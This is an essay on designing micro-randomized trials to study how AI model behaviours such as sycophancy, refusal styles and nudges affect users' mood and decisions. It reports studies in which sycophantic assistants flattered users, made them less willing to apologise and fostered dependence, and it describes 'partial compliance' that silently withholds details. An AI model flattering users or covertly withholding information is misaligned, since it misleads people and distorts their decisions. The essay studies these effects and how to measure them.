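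Students who received tailored suggestions used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than those who received the text report (p = .014), and their saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. For hot water, the difference in saving rate was 9.8 points (p = .087). The picture alone brought no clear improvement, so the tailored parts probably produced most of the effect. The trial can't separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the scenario or the estimate, because one group received all of them. The electricity result also covers only 169 of the 233 students, because the team excluded those with too many missing or invalid readings.

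A researcher checked every tailored suggestion for safety before it went out. That is feasible for 78 people once a week, but not for a live chat, where a fixed set of sentences is safer. Li and colleagues also randomized each student only once, so they measured the effect of five weeks of nudging, not of a single message.

The nearest example for prompts to reflect is *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of AI suggestions that appear beside the chat while a couple argues. For four weeks, participants opened the app whenever they felt a conflict starting. The analysis included only those who had used each of three kinds of intervention in a separate conflict. It therefore excluded couples who quarrelled fewer than three times or gave up on the app after one bad experience. An MRT would randomize the kind of intervention at every conflict and keep everyone in the analysis.

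The wording of a nudge is part of the treatment too. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) gave 158 people chatbots that followed the same plan until the last message, which was direct, polite or in a third style. The paper reports a trade-off between engagement and reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. People will also start to ignore a sentence repeated forty times, as they seem to have done with the HeartSteps suggestions. Researchers could write a few dozen versions of each nudge and draw one at random each time, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.

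### Refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of refusal with full compliance. A flat refusal says only something like "I can't answer that." An explained refusal adds the reason. A redirection declines the request but offers related, safer information. Partial compliance gives general information on the topic but leaves out the details the user could act on, without saying so.

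The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated replies to eight requests, for a total of 3,840 rated replies. Half of each person's requests had an innocent motive and half had a harmful one. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone looking for material to use against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Each participant saw every kind of refusal once and full compliance four times, and rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the assistant again.

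All four kinds of refusal lowered the positive ratings. Flat refusals lowered them most, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, with explained refusals rated slightly higher, particularly on transparency. The user's motive barely affected the ratings, so people playing a user with bad intentions also preferred to get what they asked for. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant should have refused. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance on their own, and that the reward models used to train assistants often ranked it last.

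Partial compliance may work only when users don't notice it. An honest version would tell users what the assistant left out, but it would then resemble a redirection, and redirections did worse. The study also used single replies to requests that participants had not made themselves, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in their roles. Someone who needs an answer may react more strongly, or may just rephrase the question.

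In an MRT, the assistant should first decide by its ordinary rules whether to refuse, and randomization should then set only the style of the refusal. Some refusals must not be randomized. The rest could be randomly assigned to a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, or partial help that the assistant says is partial. A useful outcome to measure would be what the user does next, such as giving up, rewording the request or looking elsewhere. Because any one user is rarely refused, a trial would need many users to compare all three styles.

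### Compared with what?

The effect of sycophancy depends on what the user would have received instead. In an invented example, 40% of users plan to apologise to their sister after talking to a sycophantic assistant.

| Alternative | Users who plan to apologise | Effect of the sycophantic assistant, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The product's default assistant | 42% | −2 |
| A talk with a friend | 45% | −5 |
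| A neutral assistant | 50% | −10 |
| A challenging assistant | 65% | −25 |

A press release could report any of these numbers as the effect of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the neutral assistant as their main comparison because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects. Their results support this choice. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups was not statistically significant.

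In a study published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to apologise than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* points out that one of the experiments instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so condemnation may have produced part of the difference.

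Using the product's default version as the comparison has a different drawback, because the default may already be sycophantic. Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with no special instructions. As Lee recounts, people liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, while those with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. A trial that compared only those two would probably have found little difference, which could be misread as evidence that validation is harmless. The experiment covered one conversation per person and measured engagement, not the quality of people's decisions.

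The default can also change during a trial. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, found that it had become noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The comparison condition in a trial using the live product would have changed over those days. Researchers should keep the model version fixed where they can, and record it at every decision point where they can't.

Tappin's main argument is that, to find out whether chatbots harm people, researchers should compare using one with whatever people would otherwise have done. He cites an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes with GPT-3, with an anonymous stranger online, on YouTube or alone with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while YouTube and time alone did not reduce it. A sympathetic spouse might well reduce it more than any of these, or agree with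 the user even more readily than a sycophantic chatbot would.

An MRT that randomizes replies can't show whether the assistant leaves people better or worse off than no assistant, because everyone in the trial is already talking to it. It can show which of two replies does better, a narrower finding that a developer can act on. The broader comparison would require randomizing access to the assistant and collecting good data on what people without access do instead.

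A sensible trial of sycophancy would randomize between an affirming reply, a neutral reply and the product's default reply. Comparing the affirming reply with the neutral one isolates the effect of affirmation, and comparing either with the default shows how much would change if the company switched to it. A challenging reply could be a fourth option, but each comparison would then have fewer observations.

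### Checking that the treatment happened

A *manipulation check* tests whether the assistant behaved as its assigned treatment required. For their checks, Ibrahim and colleagues ran their assistants on benchmark questions before the experiments, had a language model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how much their assistant had validated or challenged them.

Participants can report how validating a reply felt, but someone who enjoyed the chat may rate it as more validating for that reason, and asking after every reply would draw attention to the treatment. Independent human raters are less involved, but they are slow and expensive. An automated classifier can score every reply in the trial, but a language model that leans towards affirmation may also fail to recognise affirmation in the replies it scores. The practical approach is to have people rate a few hundred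 replies, check that the classifier's scores agree with theirs, and use the classifier for the rest.

The checks have to cover difficult users as well as polite ones. Before the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the researchers tested whether the chatbot stayed respectful in conversations with simulated Democratic and Republican participants, some of whom wrote toxic messages. The highest toxicity score of any chatbot reply was 0.27, within the non-toxic range. The researchers later scored the chatbot's replies to real participants and found the same pattern.

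Checks should also cover unintended differences between the replies. In one of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in how much information and practical advice people felt they got from the sycophantic and neutral assistants. But an analysis of the advice given in their three-week study found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people. The measured effect of affirmation therefore includes the effect of different advice. Differences in length are a more common problem. If affirming replies are twice as long, users may feel better because of the extra attention. Adjusting for length in the analysis won't reliably fix this, because the treatment itself caused the difference. Matching the replies for length before users see them is safer.

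Suppose a user writes that their sister forgot their birthday dinner and left them waiting in a restaurant for an hour, that they have decided to skip her dinner next week, and that she calls this petty. A rewriting step could produce these two versions:

| Part of the reply | Affirming version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | An hour alone in a restaurant on your birthday sounds painful. | An hour alone in a restaurant on your birthday sounds painful. |
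| The user's decision | You are right to skip her dinner, and it isn't petty. | You plan to skip her dinner, and she calls it petty. |
| Advice | If you talk to her before then, you could tell her about that hour and ask what happened. | If you talk to her before then, you could tell her about that hour and ask what happened. |

Both versions are 40 words long and offer the same sympathy and advice. The affirming one is sycophantic because the assistant has heard only one side and doesn't know why the sister forgot. The pair still isn't perfectly matched, because repeating "petty" without comment might strike some users as a mild rebuke. A challenging version would be harder to match because it needs a reason, which adds content the other versions lack.

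Before using such pairs, a team could run these tests:

- **Affirmation.** Show raters the user's message and both replies in random order, and ask which one takes the user's side more. Zheng and colleagues kept a request only if at least five of six raters agreed about its motive, and a similar threshold would work here.
- **Everything else.** Have other raters score each reply separately for warmth, helpfulness and clarity. Decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable.
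- **Countable features.** Compare the number of words, questions, factual claims and suggestions automatically.
- **Rewording.** Change the sister to a brother, or make the message angrier, and generate the pair again. Calacci notes that small changes of this kind can flip a model's advice.
- **Position in the chat.** Place the pair after two turns and after twenty, and after several affirming replies. Both the raters' judgements and the rewriting step may change with the context.
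- **Failures.** Run several hundred realistic messages through the whole system and read the worst pairs, because a good average can hide replies that are identical or absurd.

Some pairs will still fail in live use. If the system checks both versions before randomizing, it can treat any moment when a pair fails as unavailable and send the ordinary reply. If researchers instead delete failed replies after the trial, they may delete more from one treatment than the other, and the comparison would no longer be randomized.

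## Setting the moments of randomization when the user starts the conversation

HeartSteps could randomize at lunchtime whether or not the participant was thinking about exercise. A chat assistant can randomize only after the user has written something, and its earlier replies may affect whether the user comes back.

### Clock-driven and user-started decision points

Researchers fix clock-driven decision points in advance, so treatment cannot change how many a participant has. Liao and colleagues give examples ranging from every two minutes, for an app that checks whether someone recovering from alcohol dependence is within ten feet of a liquor store, to once a month, for a program that chooses which health habit to work on next.

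A user-started decision point occurs only when the participant does something, such as pressing the "panic" button that Liao and colleagues mention for people who need help. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* gives the hypothetical example of a smoker who asks an app for help with a craving, and suggests randomizing the order in which the app lists coping strategies. Opening a chat is also a user-started event, and people differ greatly in how often they do it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks and asked them to use it for whatever they would normally ask a language model. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, but one sent 14 and another 277. In an average over messages, the heaviest user would count about 20 times as much as the lightest.

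The problem is worse if the treatment changes how often people return. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants were more willing to use a sycophantic model again than a non-sycophantic one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Both results concern what people said they wanted, so nobody yet knows how many extra conversations sycophancy produces over several weeks.

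To see the effect of those extra conversations, suppose a trial has 200 users, and each conversation has a 0.5 probability of being affirming. Half of the users like affirmation, and an affirming conversation raises their mood by 1 point. It lowers the other users' mood by 1 point, so the average effect across users is zero. Users who like affirmation and have an affirming first conversation come back for four more. Everyone else has only one conversation.

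| Users | Conversations each | Conversations in total | Effect of affirmation on mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fans, first conversation affirming | 5 | 250 | +1 |
| 50 fans, first conversation neutral | 1 | 50 | +1 |
| 100 other users | 1 | 100 | −1 |

Fans account for 300 of the 400 conversations, so the average effect over conversations is +0.5. This average also depends on the probability of affirmation set by the trial. It would be +0.33 with a probability of 0.25 and +0.6 with 0.75, even though each user would respond the same way. The average effect is zero in the first conversation and +1 in all later ones because the people who disliked affirmation have left by then. An analyst who plotted the effect by conversation number might wrongly conclude that people come to like affirmation over time.

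Both averages are correct, but a developer may care about the typical conversation, while a regulator will usually care about the typical person. Dividing each conversation's weight by the user's total number of conversations does not correctly convert one average into the other. In the example, this gives −0.25 because it reduces the weight of the first conversations that went well.

A partial solution is to randomize at most one conversation a day. Every participant in an eight-week trial then has 56 possible decision points, and users count as unavailable on days when they don't start a conversation. Earlier flattery can still make some users available more often, but heavy users can't dominate the results as much, and researchers can see who stayed away. Researchers should also report the effect of each user's first randomized conversation separately, because no earlier treatment in the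 trial can have influenced who had one.

### By turn, conversation, day or week

At the average rate in Jain and colleagues' study, a user would send 360 messages on 40 days over eight weeks. If the user sends six messages per conversation, that makes 60 conversations.

| Unit | Randomizations per user in eight weeks | How the assistant appears to the user | Earlier treatments in the model's input |
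|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 360 | It may take the user's side in one reply and hold back in the next | Earlier replies in the same chat, and stored memories |
| Conversation | 60 | Consistent within a chat, different between chats | Stored memories, and any old chat the user reopens |
| Day | 40 | Consistent all day | Stored memories and reopened chats from earlier days |
| Week | 8 | Mostly like a single assistant, with occasional changes | Memories from earlier weeks, especially just after a switch |

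Randomizing by turn works well for a nudge, because adding a sentence about taking a break doesn't commit the assistant to a position. It works badly for sycophancy, because an assistant that tells a user they were right to shout at their sister, then takes no position two messages later, will seem inconsistent. The trial would then partly measure the effect of that inconsistency. Conversations are a more natural unit for sycophancy, though days are better if users tend to return to the same quarrel several times in an evening, and weeks are better if the effect takes time to build.

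Shorter units also make outcomes harder to attribute. If the outcome is whether the user phones their sister within 24 hours, the user may have one conversation or five in that time. The method in *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* extends to periods with a varying number of decision points, but only for yes-or-no outcomes like this one.

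### Contamination through memory

An assistant may carry memories of the user into a new chat. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, system prompts extracted from assistants suggest that most add a fixed set of memories about the user to the model's input at the start of each conversation. These memories can make a model more agreeable. Jain and colleagues had five models give personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's chats. With the profile, overly agreeable answers became 45% more common for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. So an assistant that starts out neutral may not stay neutral over six weeks.

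Memory can also carry the effect of one treatment into the next conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user defends a mistaken belief, stored them in one of three commercial memory systems, and then asked a model a question on the subject. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history. With the memory system Zep, the model switched 24.8% of the time on moral questions if the assistant in the stored conversation had been supportive, and 15.7% if it had been critical. A user assigned a supportive assistant on Monday would therefore tend to get a more sycophantic one on Tuesday, regardless of which treatment they were assigned that day.

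With Mem0, which stores short snippets of text, the assistant's earlier stance made little difference (43.7% versus 42.1%). But when the simulated user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. A treatment that changes what the user says can therefore carry over through memory, even if the memory keeps only the user's side of the conversation.

Like other carryover, contamination makes the causal excursion effect depend on the trial's own mix of treatments, but does not bias it. A product that always or never affirms its users would not have a memory of both affirming and neutral conversations, as the assistant in the trial can.

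The simplest remedy is to erase the assistant's memory after each conversation, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their three-week study. Users then have to repeat background, such as who their sister is, in every conversation, and people with a modern assistant may not put up with that for long. Users also still remember earlier conversations themselves. Participants in that study felt increasingly understood over the weeks, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, even though neither kept a record of earlier chats.

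Researchers could instead keep a separate memory for each condition, so that affirming conversations draw only on earlier affirming ones. This preserves some continuity, but a user who writes "as I told you yesterday" will often find that the assistant has no record of it, which is irritating and may reveal the experiment. As a compromise, researchers could use one shared memory that stores names, dates and preferences but leaves out opinions and anything the assistant said about who was right. This filter is imperfect because an earlier reply may have brought about a stored fact, such as "the user has stopped speaking to their sister".

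Longer blocks reduce the number of switches. If the treatment changes weekly, researchers can clear the memory at each change and ignore outcomes from the first day or two afterwards. But each user is then randomized eight times instead of 60, and researchers measure the effect of a week of affirmation rather than of one conversation. Fresh and Shin discuss a more drastic option, restricting each reply to a fixed set of messages. This makes the same histories recur, so they are easier to compare, but Fresh and Shin worry that an exchange without freedom of expression may hardly count as a conversation.

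Daily randomization can have the same problem outside chat. In the 30-day study *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), participants filled in a short survey each day, and the system then randomly chose one of five models to write their motivational message. The study defines a participant's history as the last ten interactions, including the messages. Any model that received this history would have had other models' messages in its input.

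### When the assistant should not randomize

Availability rules for an assistant have to account for what the user writes, which was unnecessary for an app like HeartSteps. A trial should exclude messages that hint at suicide, other self-harm, abuse or a medical emergency, as well as requests for dangerous help. Researchers can add milder exclusions to avoid annoying users. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* mentions a commercial wellness app whose researchers stopped sending prompts to anyone who had ignored a certain number of recent ones.

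The system must apply these rules before randomization, using only information available by then. Some users will mention suicide only later, for example in the twelfth message of a conversation that began with a complaint about work. The assistant should then drop the assigned treatment at once, but the conversation must stay in the analysis under its original assignment, because an affirming assistant might make users more likely to confide such thoughts.

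The classifier that detects these messages will also miss some. If 300 users have 60 conversations each and 1% of the conversations mention self-harm, a classifier that catches 95% of those 180 conversations will miss nine. The instructions for every condition therefore need their own safety limits, and the classifier should exclude doubtful cases even though this leaves less data.

The rule is stricter for refusals, which the trial can randomize only when either answer would be acceptable. If a user wants help with a cutting message to their sister, an assistant could reasonably decline or write a milder version. If someone asks how to get into their sister's email account, only refusing is acceptable, so the trial can't randomize the response. The trial can therefore show how refusing borderline requests affects users, but not whether refusals in general protect people or drive them to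 worse sources, because it never varies the refusals that matter most.

In trials of assistants, the reason to treat some moments as unavailable for randomization, such as when a user is suicidal, is ethical. Lin and Qian write that a comparison at unavailable moments is neither identifiable without further assumptions nor of scientific interest. Their second point holds for suggesting a walk to someone who is driving, but how an assistant should answer a suicidal user is of great interest. Researchers should report how many moments they excluded and of what kind.

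### Choosing the probabilities

Burden on participants is one reason to depart from equal probabilities. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* explains that the BariFit team expected participants to accept about 1.5 activity suggestions a day. With five decision points a day, that meant a probability of 0.15 for each of two kinds of suggestion and 0.7 for none. The HeartSteps team instead raised its planned probability of sending a suggestion from 0.4 to 0.6, because people in pilot tests missed about one suggestion a day when their phones were in a bag or coat pocket.

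An assistant's burdensome treatments are probably challenges and reminders, not affirmation. If nobody knows when in a chat a reminder to take a break works best, the system can randomize at every turn with a probability of 0.05, which gives one reminder in 20 turns on average. However, the information in each draw is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of treatment, so a trial with p = 0.1 needs almost three times as many decision points as one with p = 0.5.

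*Stratified randomization* uses different probabilities in different states, so that rare states yield enough data. Suppose a user has 60 conversations, three of them while distressed, and the assistant affirms the user with probability 0.2. On average, it affirms the user in 0.6 distressed conversations. Raising the probability to 0.5 in distressed conversations alone increases that to 1.5. The system has to classify the user's state before randomizing. The analysis has to account for the different probabilities, because otherwise affirmation would seem to cause the low mood that distressed users already had.

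*Adaptive randomization* changes the probabilities as results arrive. A bandit algorithm, for example, increasingly chooses the option that has worked best so far while still sometimes trying the others. A floor and a ceiling on the probabilities, such as 0.2 and 0.8, keep every option in use so that the options can still be compared. They also keep single observations from dominating the analysis, because analysts often weight each observation by the inverse of its probability. A conversation that had a 0.02 chance of receiving its treatment then counts as 50, while one with a 0.2 chance counts as five.

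*Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* notes that bandit algorithms assume stable rewards, an assumption that is usually wrong when people's behaviour is changing. With assistants, the choice of reward is another risk. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt better after sycophantic conversations throughout the three weeks, so an algorithm that maximized mood after each chat would probably learn to favour sycophantic replies. Fixed randomization probabilities are better for a trial meant to measure sycophancy.

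### A schedule for an eight-week trial

This fictional trial measures how one affirming conversation about a personal conflict affects the user's mood the next morning. The participants are adults who already discuss personal matters with the assistant.

A decision point occurs when a user first describes something they did or plan to do in a conflict and their own account gives reason to question that action. The system then randomizes the treatment, which lasts until the conversation ends. Each user has at most one decision point a day, with days running from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Later conversations that day get the product's default assistant. A user who chats on 40 days and brings up a suitable conflict on a quarter of them supplies ten randomized conversations.

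The system does not randomize if it detects signs of self-harm, abuse, a medical emergency or a request for help with something dangerous. It also does not randomize in old chats that the user has reopened, or on days when the user has switched the experiment off.

In ordinary conversations, the assistant is affirming with probability 0.25, neutral with probability 0.25 and the default version with probability 0.5. If the user sounds distressed but shows no sign of danger, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With two distressed conversations per user, 100 users would have about 80 affirming and 80 neutral ones, instead of 50 of each. Both sets of probabilities stay the same for all eight weeks.

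**Memory.** All conditions share a memory of names, dates and preferences, without opinions or verdicts.

**Log.** For every conversation, randomized or not, the system records:

- the time, and the time since the user's last conversation
- whether the user was available and, if not, why
- the classification as ordinary or distressed, all three probabilities and the result of the draw
- the model version, the instructions and the memories in the model's input
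- the number of affirming conversations in the past week
- any point at which the assistant abandoned the treatment for safety reasons

A question about mood goes to every participant each morning, including those who did not chat the day before. One user's week might look like this:

| Time | What the user does | Status | Probabilities (affirming / neutral / default) | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
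| Monday, 21:10 | Plans to skip their sister's dinner because she forgot theirs | Available, ordinary | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.5 | Neutral |
| Monday, 22:40 | Returns to the same quarrel | Already randomized that day | No draw | Default |
| Tuesday | Does not open the app | No conversation | No draw | None |
| Wednesday, 23:50 | Writes in tears that they have told her never to call again | Available, distressed | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | Affirming |
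| Thursday, 20:05 | Asks for a lentil recipe | No conflict | No draw | Default |
| Friday, 18:30 | Writes that they would rather not wake up tomorrow | Unavailable, possible self-harm | No draw | Default, with its usual safety reply |

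## Measuring wellbeing and decisions soon after the assistant acts

In the fictional trial above, every participant reports their mood each morning. The researchers could instead ask whether each participant has spoken to their sister, use a classifier to check the transcripts for signs of distress, or count how often participants return to the assistant. The same reply can look helpful on one measure and harmful on another, so researchers who rely on the wrong measure may favour the worse assistant.

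### What a proximal outcome has to do

A proximal outcome must be able to change soon after a decision point. In an example from *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing among trial designs, the outcome is whether a smoker lapses in the next three hours. An assistant's reply on one evening will hardly change a user's score on a questionnaire about loneliness over the past month.

Participants also have to be able to complete the measure many times. A 20-question survey about a relationship may work well once, but few people will answer it carefully on 40 mornings.

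Finally, a change in the proximal outcome has to cause a change in the distal one. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* says it is crucial that this link is already well established. Taking medication is a suitable proximal outcome for people with chronic mental illness, because there is ample evidence that those who keep taking it recover better. There is no comparable evidence linking mood after a chat to loneliness three months later. A correlation wouldn't show that one causes the other, because people whose lives are going well tend to be both happier after a chat and less lonely.

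The same review advises measuring the outcome within the shortest time in which researchers expect a change. This suits a breathing exercise, but for flattery the shortest window is probably the worst one, because it captures the user's pleasure at being praised before they have acted on the praise. Measuring the next morning is a compromise, since the pleasure has had time to fade and not much else has happened yet.

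### One-item mood reports

A single question about mood takes seconds to answer, so it is easy to repeat. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analysed an MRT with 373 adults in the United States. Each day for 60 days, the system sent them either nothing or a tip from one of six categories, such as coping with distress or getting on with other people. Three hours later, it sent a text message that asked, "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?"

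No category raised mood by more than 0.06 points on average. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.92, so even the largest estimate was below 0.03 standard deviations. Given the standard errors, an average effect above about 0.16 points is unlikely for any category. Two kinds of tip seemed to help people in poor or fair health when the tips arrived in the morning, but the researchers examined many combinations of message, person and time, so this result needs to be replicated.

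Sleep, work and other people all affect mood, so a single text message or chatbot reply is only one influence among many. A tip could also have helped in a way a mood rating doesn't capture, for example by prompting someone to ring a friend the following week.

Asking people about their mood may itself affect it. These participants belonged to a larger trial of 1,121 people, in which symptoms of depression fell by 25% over the 60 days. The groups that received tips did not differ significantly from a control group that got the daily mood question but no tips. Rating their mood may have helped people, or they may have signed up at a low point and recovered anyway. In an MRT, everyone gets the question whichever treatment they are assigned, so such an effect does not favour either treatment, though it may leave less room for improvement.

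The timing of the question should not depend on when the conversation ends, because the treatment can affect how long the conversation lasts. If affirming conversations run until midnight and neutral ones until ten, more people would be tired when answering a question at the end of an affirming conversation. In a study of smokers described in *Data integration methods for micro-randomized trials* (2024), the app asked its questions about an hour after randomization. Asking at a fixed time each morning also avoids the problem.

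### Short surveys and missing answers

With a slightly longer survey, researchers can ask users how stressed they are, who they think was to blame for a quarrel, and what they have done since. Researchers call repeated surveys in daily life *ecological momentary assessment*. The usual worry is that people get tired of answering them.

Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, tested whether five features of survey design affect how many surveys people complete. They randomized 411 American adults to 15 or 25 questions per survey, two or four surveys a day, fixed or random times, different payment schemes, and different types of answer scale. Over 28 days, participants completed 83.8% of the surveys, and none of the five features made a significant difference. Adding a few questions may therefore have little effect on completion.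 But participants could earn up to $152, which a company is unlikely to pay its ordinary users, and people with current depression completed fewer surveys than others.

Even so, people tend to answer less often as a study goes on. *Evaluating Declines in Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment* followed 257 smokers for nine weeks. At the start, they completed 86% of the scheduled morning surveys and 58% of those that arrived at random times. Completion of the morning surveys then fell by about 2% a week, which would bring it to roughly 70% by the ninth week. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries received an average of 11.5 surveys a day and completed 63.4% of them, with better rates in the morning than later in the day. Completion fell faster in a pooled analysis of ten studies cited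 in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, from 83% on the first day to 73% on the fifth. According to the same paper, meta-analyses have not consistently found lower completion rates in longer studies than in shorter ones, though overall rates can hide a decline within each study. One short survey at a fixed time each morning looks like the safest choice for an eight-week trial.

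People may skip surveys when they feel bad, so the missing answers may be the ones that matter most for measuring wellbeing. *Momentary Factors and Study Characteristics Associated With Participant Burden and Protocol Adherence* reports that surveys felt more burdensome on days when people were in a low mood or more stressed than the day before.

Worse, the treatment may affect who answers. Suppose the assistant's reply has no effect on mood, and half of the users wake up with a mood of 3 and half with a mood of 7. After an affirming reply, 80% of both groups answer the morning survey. After a challenging reply, 80% of the users with a mood of 7 answer, but only 40% of those with a mood of 3 do, because they are tired of being questioned. The average recorded mood is then 5 after affirmation and about 5.7 after a challenge, so an analyst comparing the two would wrongly conclude that challenging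 replies improve mood.

Statistical corrections for missing answers exist, but the one proposed in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2024) assumes that the recorded history and the treatment account for any link between a person's mood and whether they answer. It is better to lose fewer answers in the first place, and to record whether each missing one was due to a dismissed notification, a phone that was off or a software fault. Researchers should also compare response rates between the treatments before they look at mood. Dropping people who answer too few surveys, as the study of smokers did with 11 of its 114 participants, can introduce the same bias if the treatment made them stop answering.

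The survey should come from a separate app, because users may assume that a question from the assistant is about the assistant. The assistant should not see the answers either. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* warns against paying people for answers that the system also uses to tailor its treatment. Users of the finished product would not be paid and would probably answer less often, so the tailoring would work differently for them.

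### What people decide and what they do

Decisions are a more direct measure of what many people fear from sycophancy, and they can change immediately. In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read one reply that either endorsed or criticized the person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

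Afterwards, all participants rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The table gives the effects of the sycophantic reply on these seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
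| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Neither the wording nor the label significantly changed how sycophancy affected these two ratings. The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller in the live chat than in the first experiment, so imagined dilemmas are a poor guide to the effect size researchers should expect in a field trial. If the two live-chat groups were about equal in size, the confidence intervals imply standardized effect sizes of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. HeartSteps had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.1.

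A trial with ordinary users will probably find an effect smaller than 0.26. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, and Cheng and colleagues included no neutral one because people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. They also sought out ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly because people's beliefs about these can shift, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper. Eight turns with a chatbot may not change how a user sees a ten-year feud.

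Willingness to apologize is also only an intention. Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by analysing letters that participants wrote to the other person, although writing a letter for researchers is easier than sending one. In these letters, 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

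In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, since the chatbot gave some advice about hobbies too. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what the advice sessions added than the 75.6% figure.

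The researchers also combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, within three weeks of the conversation, they scored only 0.02 points lower (0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Measuring wellbeing only at the end of the chat would have made the advice sessions look harmful. People may have scored lower at first just because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about gardening.

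The study also gives a reason not to use one outcome as a stand-in for another. Advice sessions made people more likely to report following advice, but left them no better off than a chat about hobbies. People who followed advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true in the control group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Participants may also have misremembered what they did, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

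Recording the user's choice directly avoids faulty memory and survey fatigue. If the assistant can send messages or book appointments, its log records whether the user sent the apology or booked the counselling session. If it can't, it could offer to help write to the other person and record whether the user accepts. The offer would have to be the same under every treatment. It is also a nudge, so it may increase apologies across the trial.

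Such choices are rare, however. A user with ten randomized conversations about conflicts may apologize only twice. The log also omits apologies made outside the assistant, such as when a user phones their sister. If affirmation makes people more likely to handle a quarrel through the assistant, it could increase recorded apologies without increasing the total. Asking users in a survey whether they have tried to make up with anyone would help detect this. An apology also isn't always a good outcome, for instance when someone apologizes to a partner who mistreats them.

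### Transcript ratings

A classifier, usually a second language model, can score the user's distress in every conversation without asking the user anything, but its score may not match how the user feels. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants to rate how severe their problem was and had GPT-4o rate the same thing from the transcript. The two ratings correlated at only 0.35.

In a trial of assistant behaviour, the classifier may also respond to the assistant's wording. If an affirming assistant writes "that must have been devastating", a classifier that is given the whole transcript may score the user as more distressed than someone who typed the same words but got a neutral reply. Researchers can test for this by replacing the assistant's replies in finished transcripts with those from the other treatment, while leaving the user's messages unchanged. Any change in the score is then an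 error.

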